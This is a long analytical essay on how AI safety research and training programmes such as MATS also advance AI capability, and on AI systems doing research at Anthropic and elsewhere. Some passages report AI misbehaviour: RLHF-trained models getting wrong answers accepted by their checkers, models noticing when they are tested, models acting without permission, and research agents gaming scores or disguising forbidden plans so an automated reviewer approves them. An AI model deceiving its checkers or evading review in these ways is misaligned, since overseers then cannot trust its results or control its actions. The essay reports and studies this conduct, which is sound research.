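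Frisch and Peierls had reasoned in much the same way in 1940. They believed that a dangerous technology was coming and that it would be better for responsible people to have it first. But they feared a wartime enemy, while OpenAI's founders feared Google. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI to start their own company, and each new company gave the others another competitor to worry about.

All three have contributed a lot to both sides. DeepMind built AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It also had one of the first safety teams at a large AI company. OpenAI showed with GPT-3 how much a language model could gain from sheer size, and then released ChatGPT. Anthropic did much of the leading work on interpretability, and in 2023 it published a policy tying safety measures to the capabilities of its models, which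 other companies imitated. A rough comparison is possible:

| Company | Founded | Notable models in 2025 | Conference papers on safety, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (models: all of Google) | 2010 | 12 | 107 |
| OpenAI | 2015 | 19 | 74 |
| Anthropic | 2021 | 7 | 51 |

Together, these companies released 40 percent of the year's notable models but had authors on at most 10 percent of the safety papers. The comparison is somewhat unfair because they publish much of their safety research on their own websites. They also know things about their models that outsiders cannot study.

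Competition has made some of the founders' promises hard to keep. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* reports that Anthropic removed a core safety commitment in early 2026. That June the company released Claude Fable 5, which was much more capable than its earlier public models. *AISN #75* notes that Anthropic was also calling for an option to slow or temporarily pause AI development.

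### Training on human feedback

The best-known case of safety research also advancing AI capability began with the difficulty of telling a machine what to do. In 2016, OpenAI researchers rewarded a program for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it circled, hitting the same targets, without ever finishing the race. A much more capable system that pursued the wrong goal as literally could do serious damage.

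People can often recognise good behaviour they cannot define. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing a person pairs of short clips and asking which looked better. The robot learned from about 900 comparisons, which took the person less than an hour. The researchers hoped to extend the method to tasks too complicated for anyone to specify.

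For a language model, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually works like this:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
2. The model produces several answers to each new request, and people rank them.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to answers that people prefer.
4. The developer adjusts the first model so that its answers earn higher scores.

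If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of one point gives 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the rankings as well as possible. In the last step the developer also penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point, because it would otherwise learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

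The commercial value became obvious in 2022, when OpenAI published its results with InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model was much better at doing what people asked, though it did not know more. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT, released that November, which reached an estimated 100 million users in two months. Google hurried to release a rival, and Microsoft invested billions more in OpenAI.

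RLHF also made models more polite and less willing to help with crimes. It is a weaker safeguard against more capable systems because it rewards whatever people approve of, including convincing mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) had people check a model's answers to difficult reading and programming questions. After RLHF, the model was no better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming.

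After ChatGPT's release, Christiano argued that safety researchers should not avoid everything that makes AI more useful. Customers also want reliable and honest systems, so a strict rule against such work would exclude many realistic approaches to safety and would delay AI only slightly. He guessed that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety without considering whether their work also advanced capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1 percent. Even adding another tenth of researchers to capability work might speed it up by only 3 percent, because researchers get in one another's way and progress depends so much on computing power.

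He also objected to judging research by its ratio of safety to capability. Suppose one project produces 1 unit of safety progress and no capability, and another produces 10 units of safety and 1 of capability. The first has the better ratio. But if each unit of capability cancels *X* units of safety, the second is worth 10 − *X* units, which is more than the first if *X* is less than 9.

A critic replied that OpenAI's alignment team had made ChatGPT arrive far earlier, which drew Google and billions of dollars into the race. The critic thought researchers under commercial pressure could always persuade themselves that a capability advance would eventually help safety, and so wanted them to choose topics that affect general capability as little as possible. Christiano blamed the way OpenAI released ChatGPT more than the research behind it. Anthropic had trained a similar assistant earlier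 and kept it private. He thought that when people worried about safety had sped up AI, they had mostly done so on purpose, above all by training GPT-3.

Christiano's percentages are guesses about typical safety research, and RLHF was not typical. But OpenAI had been selling access to models trained with RLHF since January 2022 without causing a boom, which supports his view that the free public release mattered more. Google also had chatbots it had not released. RLHF research probably brought the boom forward by months, and perhaps a year. Training GPT-3 may have brought it forward more, since few other companies were then willing to spend so much on a single language model.

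### Tests that confuse safety with capability

If safety and capability overlap this much, a company may describe ordinary progress as safety progress. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) call this "safetywashing" in a paper of that name. They gave dozens of language models standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, combined the results into one capability score for each model, and measured how closely the models' results on safety tests correlated with that score.

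Scores on many of the safety tests correlated closely with models' general capability. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat popular misconceptions. It was much weaker for tests of social bias and of resistance to attempts to bypass a model's restrictions. More capable models did worse on a test that penalises knowledge useful for making weapons.

If a quality improves with capability, developers will improve it anyway as they build larger models. Even when that quality is worth having, an extra safety researcher adds less by working on it than by working on a problem that greater capability doesn't affect or makes worse. The correlations come from comparing whole models, so they don't show what any particular research project contributed.

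Later work tried to separate safety from capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren et al., 2025) tests what a model believes, then pressures it to say something else. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest about them. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that the best models could distinguish tests from real use far better than chance, though not as well as people could. A more capable model might therefore score well on safety partly because it can tell it is being tested.

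AI executives have argued that there is no inherent conflict between making models more capable and making them safe, because more capable models mostly follow their users' intentions better. They may be right about the average case, but rare failures can do more damage as models become more capable.

### Did concern about AI do net harm?

In March 2026 Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) published *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Capacity-building means getting more people into the field, for example through courses, conferences and student groups. One reader objected that, loosely speaking, such efforts had produced DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The reader wrote that capacity-building has probably been "strongly net negative to date" if the three companies count, but was not sure that they should.

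The AI risk community helped DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to varying degrees. Its members introduced DeepMind's founders to an investor, gave money to OpenAI and led Anthropic's first funding round. Many of Anthropic's early employees also came from the community. Still, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis had wanted to build intelligent machines long before he met any of these people, and other investors would probably have backed him.

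Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought the objection plausible but not obviously right. He replied that anyone who counts harms that broadly must count benefits the same way. The same community had warned about AI for many years, and politicians, journalists and researchers now turn to it for ideas. He thought this might outweigh the harm from the acceleration.

Bergal gave a similar answer. She thought that if the companies had not sped up AI, the world would have gained little useful time and would have faced the same dangers with less understanding of them. She also expected further recruits to speed up AI much less than the founders had, because so many people and so much money now go into AI for other reasons.

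Her second point is stronger. One more capability researcher makes little difference to companies that already have thousands. Her view of the past is harder to assess, because it depends on what people would have done with extra time. AI would still have advanced without the three companies. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and Meta and several Chinese companies had large research groups. But OpenAI's early bet on larger models and the rush after ChatGPT may well have brought today's systems a few years earlier. Governments might have used those years to prepare, or they might have ignored AI until someone else released a chatbot.

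Habryka complained that some capacity-building undermines the rest. He expected programmes to do harm if they mostly send people to places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI, and to do good if they help others understand what is going on. By that standard, recruiting for an independent research group is very different from recruiting for a frontier company, even if both jobs have "safety" in the title.

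### Safety work inside the companies

Remmelt Ellen took this argument further in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024). He thought that safety researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic made products easier to sell and might inspire colleagues to build new capabilities. In his view, their presence also made the companies look responsible, which helped them recruit idealistic engineers and lobby politicians. He added that managers could move the researchers to other work whenever the companies needed to keep up with competitors.

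80,000 Hours, a careers charity that advertised jobs at all three companies, disagreed. It thought such a job, even outside the safety teams, could be the best step for some of its readers, though it advised them to take great care. Another reader argued that if a safety-minded applicant turned the job down, somebody less concerned would take it, and that over time the whole company would come to care less about the risks.

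This may be true of one applicant, but it is a weaker defence of the whole influx. If every safety-minded researcher refused to work for a company, the company would lose much of its expertise and part of its reputation, and it could not just hire the next person on the list. Ellen wanted a collective refusal for that reason. But a refusal by the most cautious people would leave the decisions to less cautious ones, and the companies could probably still find enough engineers to continue.

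The value of working inside an AI company depends on whether employees can change what it does. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. In early September, Jacob Coxon went further and resigned from Anthropic, after three years of researching how to train AI models, at first for OpenAI. In his view, OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

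Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That makes it harder to accuse him of promoting the company. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but expected competitive pressure to lead to shortcuts. He also thought fear of OpenAI and of China sometimes became excessive and helped justify pressing on.

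Two senior safety researchers who stayed at Anthropic partly agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, wrote that researchers could only nudge AI systems towards better behaviour. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) notes that critics dismiss such warnings as a way to raise valuations and invite rules that favour the largest companies. But a company preparing to sell shares has little obvious reason to want its staff to say that its product could kill people.

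Coxon's resignation resembles Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project, which had no visible effect on the project's timetable. Unlike Rotblat, Coxon could tell the public at once, and his post had more than 115 million views within days. Around this time, Anthropic and OpenAI both took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without permission. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said he favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules. But on 28 August OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

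## AI safety training programmes and where their graduates go

Since about 2021, a growing number of programmes have trained people to work on AI safety, mostly with charitable money. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that Coefficient Giving gave more than $150 million in 2025 through the team that supports such work. The programmes' organisers want more people to work on safeguards, but the skills they teach are also useful for building more capable AI.

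### The main programmes

MATS, originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, is the best-documented AI safety training programme. It pairs junior researchers with experienced ones from AI companies, nonprofits and government institutes. It began as a small pilot in the winter of 2021–22 and had trained 446 fellows by the time it advertised its summer 2026 programme. That programme lasted 12 weeks, in Berkeley, London or online, and gave each fellow $15,000, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals and travel. About three quarters of fellows stay on for another 6 to 12 months. In autumn 2026 MATS moved to three cohorts a year. That autumn's programme lasted 10 weeks, paid $5,000 a month and added tracks for biosecurity and for people who want to start organisations.

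MATS made offers to about 120 (5.5 percent) of the roughly 2,200 people who applied for summer 2026. A language model screened out applicants who clearly fell short and graded the rest. For experimental research, research skills made up 50 percent of the grade, technical execution 35 percent and soft skills 15 percent. The best 600 or so could then apply to particular mentors, who ranked them. One unsuccessful applicant to an earlier cohort counted 22 hours spent on forms and tests (*2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, 2025).

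MATS also tries to judge why people apply. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* describes scoring applicants from 0 to 100 on how closely their ranking of AI risks matched a reference ranking. The grading formula for experimental research had no separate term for motives, though mentors could consider them when making the final choices.

Other programmes suit different stages of a career. BlueDot Impact runs introductory online courses, and ARENA is a bootcamp of about a month in London that teaches the programming skills used in safety research. According to *Programs Directory*, a personal list of programmes, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) offers a three-month summer fellowship in London for people starting out in AI policy, and the Astra fellowship in Berkeley lasts about six months. Frontier AI companies have also begun to train people. Fellows at Anthropic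 have studied, for example, how a model's preference for owls can be passed to another model through sequences of numbers.

By one estimate, technical research fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. Some people do more than one fellowship, so adding up the programmes' totals overstates how many people they have trained. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships and found that 21.5 percent had done at least one other fellowship.

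### The size of the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on policy, advocacy and similar work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. It adds up staff at a list of organisations known for safety work, so it misses many researchers in ordinary university departments and in China. The list gave one Berkeley research centre 10 technical staff, while a member of the centre put the number at about 18. But some institutes on the list study AI ethics in general and do little work on catastrophic risks.

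Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, more recently estimated that the AI safety field has 2,000 to 4,000 full-time equivalents. He gave the figure in passing, and it may reflect a broader definition as much as real growth. Even 4,000 is small compared with the AI industry's workforce. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that the people making sure AI is safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

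In a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd estimated that the field was growing by about 25 percent a year. If the field has 2,000 to 4,000 people, that means 500 to 1,000 new jobs a year, far fewer than the number of people finishing fellowships. Departures open up more posts, however, and some fellows go back to finish their degrees. Employers also told Kidd they had money to hire but could not find enough people who met their standards. Still, recent graduates may find it harder to get safety jobs than the earlier graduates covered by the surveys.

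### What graduates do

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Seventy-two people, or 46 percent, answered. Of these, 49 percent had jobs or internships in AI alignment or control, and another 29 percent did alignment research independently. One person, or 1.4 percent, worked on capabilities.

MATS disclosed that two more alumni who worked on capabilities answered too late to be included in the statistics. People who answer late often resemble those who never answer, so the other 85 or so alumni may have gone into capabilities work more often than the respondents did. If only half of those 85 worked on safety and a fifth on capabilities, the total would be about 98 safety workers and 18 capabilities workers, a ratio of 5.4 to 1, compared with 56 to 1 among respondents alone.

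Alumni also classified their own work. Two of the three known capability workers described their jobs as pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, at Anthropic, although one added "alignment". The third was helping start-ups that aimed to improve safety, which many people would not call capability work. Independent research is an even looser category. It can mean a well-funded project or a gap between jobs. One respondent had spent years applying for safety positions and found short-term grants too stressful. Two thirds of respondents had published alignment research, but most often as a post on LessWrong.

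According to Kidd, 80 percent of the 446 fellows had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety by January 2026, though some of them were independent researchers living on grants.

Clay also found that around 80 percent of alumni were still in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. When asked about frontier companies, he estimated that 4.5 percent of the people in his dataset, or around 30, worked at these companies outside their safety teams. He described both figures as rough. He had no formal definition of safety work and judged the profiles by eye, with some help from AI tools. The dataset covered only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and it included some who were still doing the fellowship. It also mixed technical programmes with others that train policy staff and journalists, who would be unlikely to join a capability team. The 4.5 percent excludes capability researchers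 at other companies and universities, but may include lawyers or policy staff at frontier companies.

MATS gave a less favourable figure in 2026. Replying to a reader of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a commenter from MATS wrote that long-term career data showed eight alumni in safety roles for every one in a capability role. If 80 percent work on safety, about 10 percent, or some 45 people, would be in capability roles, which is seven times the share in the 2024 survey. The 2026 figure is probably more reliable, because it is based on a longer follow-up and MATS had no obvious reason to make itself look worse.

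MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. It warned that engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to respond, and treated the results as an upper bound on its impact. Even with that caveat, the employment figures don't provide a reliable ratio of safety to capability work. They list 83 to 100 percent of each cohort as working at an AI safety organisation and 50 to 100 percent as working at a frontier company, so many people must be counted in both categories. The accompanying text, however, gives 50 to 80 percent or more for safety organisations.

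In the same survey, 32 respondents said they had gained better research or technical skills, 30 said they had a stronger CV and 24 said they had made professional contacts. All of these would also help someone get a job in AI capabilities, just as nuclear training abroad could help build a power station or a bomb.

### The break-even ratio

A programme that adds *S* safety researchers and *C* capability researchers does more good than harm if the safety researchers' contribution outweighs that of the capability researchers. The break-even ratio, *C*/*S*, is the number of added capability researchers that each added safety researcher must offset.

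With eight safety hires for every capability hire, each safety researcher has to offset more than one eighth of a capability researcher. If half of the "safety" hires in fact advance capability, four of the nine people work on safety and five on capability, so each safety researcher has to offset more than 1.25 capability researchers.

| Graduates | Safety hires per capability hire | Break-even ratio |
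|---|---|---|
| MATS survey of 2024, respondents only | 56 | 0.02 |
| Same survey, with the guesses above for everyone else | 5.4 | 0.18 |
| Clay's profiles | 18 | 0.06 |
| MATS comment of 2026 | 8 | 0.125 |
| Same comment, if half the safety hires advance capability | 0.8 | 1.25 |

How many capability researchers one safety researcher offsets is a matter of judgement. In 2023 MATS estimated that one more typical MATS scholar working on safety was worth 5 to 10 typical capability researchers. It argued that most capability researchers do work of little consequence, such as image generation, and that safety has more easy problems left to solve. The 2026 commenter thought the neutral point was probably nearer 100 capability researchers per safety researcher, but that 10 was also reasonable. If any of these estimates is roughly right, every programme in the table passes easily. However, they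 all come from an organisation that trains safety researchers, and nobody has measured the ratio.

The estimates also concern typical capability researchers, but a MATS graduate who joins a pretraining team at Anthropic may advance the hazard much more than someone working on image generation. If such a person counts for 20 typical capability researchers, the break-even ratio at 8 to 1 rises from 0.125 to 2.5. The ratio passes 5, the lower end of MATS's 2023 estimate, only if the person counts for more than 40.

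Supporters of the programmes mainly argue that safety is neglected. Another reader of the essay illustrated this with invented numbers much like those in the worked example at the start, where newcomers who split evenly still improve the balance. The reader considered an even split very pessimistic for MATS. But a better balance does not help if the safeguards take a fixed amount of time, and safety's rising share of conference papers suggests that it is becoming less neglected.

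### Safety jobs that help to sell AI

The 1.25 in the table depends on how much of the work called "safety" advances capability. Kidd said in the interview that "all safety work is capabilities work". He compared capability research to an aeroplane's engine and safety research to its steering. In his view, better steering, such as training on human feedback, gives companies more reason to build faster engines.

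If he is right, sorting graduates into two groups makes little sense, and it would be better to estimate *k*, the amount each safety researcher also adds to capability, measured in capability researchers. Each safety researcher must then offset more than *C*/*S* + *k* capability researchers. With eight safety researchers for every capability researcher, the threshold is 0.625 if *k* is one half, and 1.125 if every safety researcher speeds up capability as much as a full-time capability researcher would. Ordinary spillover doesn't defeat the case for training safety researchers if each one offsets five or more capability researchers.

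A stronger objection is that some safety work is worth much less than that. One critic in the same discussion distinguished between making current models behave well and finding methods that would still work on systems far more intelligent than people. Progress on the first problem lets companies deploy more powerful models sooner. If it contributes nothing to the second, the critic argued, graduates who work on it should be counted as advancing capabilities. The critic no longer believed the most extreme version of this view but thought MATS put too little effort into the harder problem.

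Research on current models may still help with the harder problem, since some safety research needs capable systems. But a programme adds less when it supplies researchers for work that companies would pay for anyway.

Higher pay draws graduates towards companies. Kidd thought a junior engineer on a frontier company's safety team might earn around $350,000, and estimated $100,000 to $170,000 for research scientists at FAR AI, a safety nonprofit. Most of the people in Clay's dataset who still worked on safety had nonprofit jobs, so many were evidently willing to accept less. The classification problem is therefore probably smaller for the nine fellowships as a group than for the alumni who join companies.

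### Would they have entered AI anyway?

Critics also worry that programmes bring people into AI who would otherwise have stayed out of it. In 2023 MATS replied that its typical participant was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics. Only 10 percent were undergraduates, so it thought most would have worked in AI anyway. It also paid less than an industry internship and asked applicants difficult questions about AI safety, to deter people who only wanted a way into the industry. By January 2026, 20 percent of fellows had not yet earned a first degree, which weakens the reply a little. One respondent to the 2024 survey probably would not have gone into technical research without MATS and was unsure whether that was a good thing.

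The break-even ratio should really use the people a programme *adds* to each side, but the surveys only count where its graduates ended up. Suppose 90 graduates divide 8 to 1 between safety and capability. Here are two invented versions of what they would have done otherwise:

| | Safety | Capability | Outside AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the programme | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| Without it, first version | 60 | 20 | 10 |
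| Without it, second version | 72 | 2 | 16 |

The graduates' careers look the same in both versions. In the first, the programme adds 20 people to safety and takes 10 away from capability, so it helps on both counts. In the second, it adds eight people to each side, and the break-even ratio is 1.

MATS's reply is therefore strongest if its fellows would otherwise have worked on capabilities. If they would have worked on safety anyway, the programme does little harm but also adds less. Kidd has said that MATS emphasises speeding people up over converting them, because producing a researcher takes a long time and experienced mentors are scarce. A fellow who starts useful work a year early adds a year of research rather than a whole career. In the 2024 survey, 10 percent of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 percent by one to six months.

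Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, says the organisation would not exist without MATS. Alumni who started Timaeus, a research group, thought something like its research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. About 10 percent of MATS alumni have co-founded an organisation or company, so a few people may account for much of the programme's value. A few people may also account for much of its possible harm, since the harm from one graduate founding a frontier AI company could outweigh the benefit of many successful placements.

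A 2023 survey by Coefficient Giving provides broader evidence on career choices. It asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, mainly from AI, or seemed likely to, what had influenced their careers most. Sixty percent put a programme or organisation that the funder supported among their top four influences. University groups came first with 25 percent, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20 percent, while MATS, then much smaller, got 2 percent. The funder had found some respondents through the same programmes, and people may have been more likely to mention them because they knew who was asking. The survey also left out people who became interested in AI through a student group and then went to work on capabilities, so it provides little evidence on how much these programmes add to safety compared with capabilities.

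Outcome data also omit the people programmes reject. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* points out that fellowships and courses attract far more applicants than they can take. Kidd thinks the best choice for many of them may be a doctorate in computer science or a job at an ordinary technology company. MATS turned away about 2,080 people in summer 2026. If 1 percent of them went into capability research because the prospect of a safety career had drawn them towards AI, that would be about 21 people. About 12 of the 120 fellows would do capability research if 80 percent work on safety and safety workers outnumber capability researchers 8 to 1. The true figure for rejected applicants could be much lower, because many were already in AI and others will reach safety work by another route.

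Kidd has discussed getting better evidence by choosing fellows at random from among the applicants and comparing those admitted with those turned away after 6 to 18 months. Such a trial would show how admission affects a person's career, but not how many people went into AI because of advertising for careers in AI safety.

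## AI systems as a new supply of researchers

MATS took about four years to train 446 people. A company with a capable AI model can start that many copies of it in minutes, if it has enough processors. AI systems that do research are a new kind of influx because every copy has the same skills from the start, and the number of copies depends on computing power rather than universities or visas. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) thinks thousands of artificial scientists could work together on a single problem, but he also warns that they could automate error. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

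The owner of an AI system decides what the system's copies work on. Western governments spent years using grants to persuade Soviet biologists to change fields, but an AI company can move its AI researchers from capability to safety by changing their instructions. A few managers could therefore determine the split between hazard and safeguard, which in the earlier cases mostly resulted from thousands of separate career decisions.

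The Decoder describes a scenario from Anthropic in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. Anthropic believes it is on this path, although human code review has already become a bottleneck there.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI models. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, some of its employees studied Anthropic from the inside, doing roughly the work of 2.5 full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR employees held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

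METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of an index of general capability. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

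METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this is too high because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. He uses a model in which

software progress ∝ *L*<sup>0.55</sup> × *C*<sup>0.45</sup>,

where *L* is research labour, human or artificial, and *C* is the computing power available for experiments. Doubling *L* alone makes progress only 46 percent faster. To double the speed with labour alone, a company would need about three and a half times as much of it. If Anthropic expanded its research computing in step with the help it got from AI, as Tadepalli thinks it had good reason to do, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. Some of this disagreement is about bookkeeping, since a company may buy more processors precisely because AI has given it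 more experiments worth running.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, and it shows spillover, because evidence that would help governments judge the danger could also help competitors catch up. METR could still publish its main conclusions. One was that it saw no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

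In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

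In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee it, and where the computing power goes. The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains the first measure in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task. A separate Claude model then rated AI's part in it on a scale from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (AI working alone).

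By this method, Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90 percent, and did none of the work entirely alone. Anthropic's own models did the rating, which is an obvious weakness. The figure is also a poor measure of speed. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go only about 35 percent faster, because the rest would take people as long as before.

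### Choosing which experiments to run

Most tests of AI researchers mix two skills, writing code and deciding what to try. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, separated them:

1. The model under test, called the Researcher, reads the task and describes an experiment. It cannot run experiments itself.
2. A second model, the Coder, carries out the experiment on a single AI processor and reports the results. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8.
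3. The Researcher plans its next experiment, and continues until it has used 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours have passed.
4. The final score comes from test data that the Researcher has never seen.

The eight tasks included choosing training text, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task with the same Coder and limits, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison. If an expert needed 40 processor hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's "compute multiplier" was 2.

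Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, against $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of the computing power used, doubled only about every 14.6 months. Models have evidently improved more at finding a good solution quickly than at finding a much better one.

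The models were not especially original. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions had no such component either, but the experts were better at handling chance results. The best of them first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance.

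### AI researchers working on safety

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents a similar job in safety research. They chose ten failures that researchers can already measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistakes) and giving in to prompts meant to bypass a model's restrictions. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents could read one another's results and worked for up to 48 hours.

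For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

They combined the three to five benchmarks for each failure with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. On all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

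Twenty-eight safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150. But Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck.

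In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours it produced a version that scored 65 percent on automated safety audits, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. The result is encouraging for plans to have each generation of AI help align the next, though the audits covered only the same ten failures.

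The agents tended to use similar approaches. Of their methods for reducing sycophancy, 98 percent trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Trammell argues that a second copy of an idea is worth almost nothing. If so, a thousand copies of one AI researcher may be worth far less than a thousand different people. But scores kept improving while the variety of ideas stayed flat or shrank slightly, so small variations on a good method were still worth trying.

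Agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but in a few it disguised a forbidden plan so that the automated reviewer would approve it. An AI system that does research can therefore be a hazard itself, much as an untrustworthy employee can. Supervision on the necessary scale is hard. IT之家 reports that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which the 50 or so most urgent went to a person.

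Much safety research, such as work on the dangers of systems that do not exist yet, has no benchmark. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could at least recognise a promising project. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored each from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores. The study kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers felt confident and tended to agree about which was better.

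Another human researcher would agree with these choices an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40 and 60 percent in nineteen tests out of twenty, so even the best model's score was barely distinguishable from chance.

### Does easy measurement favour capability?

These results suggest that AI labour helps most where researchers can measure success quickly and cheaply. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this on four of their tasks by hiding the scoring method and the data that the Researcher normally used to check its progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts could see their scores, and might also have done worse without them.

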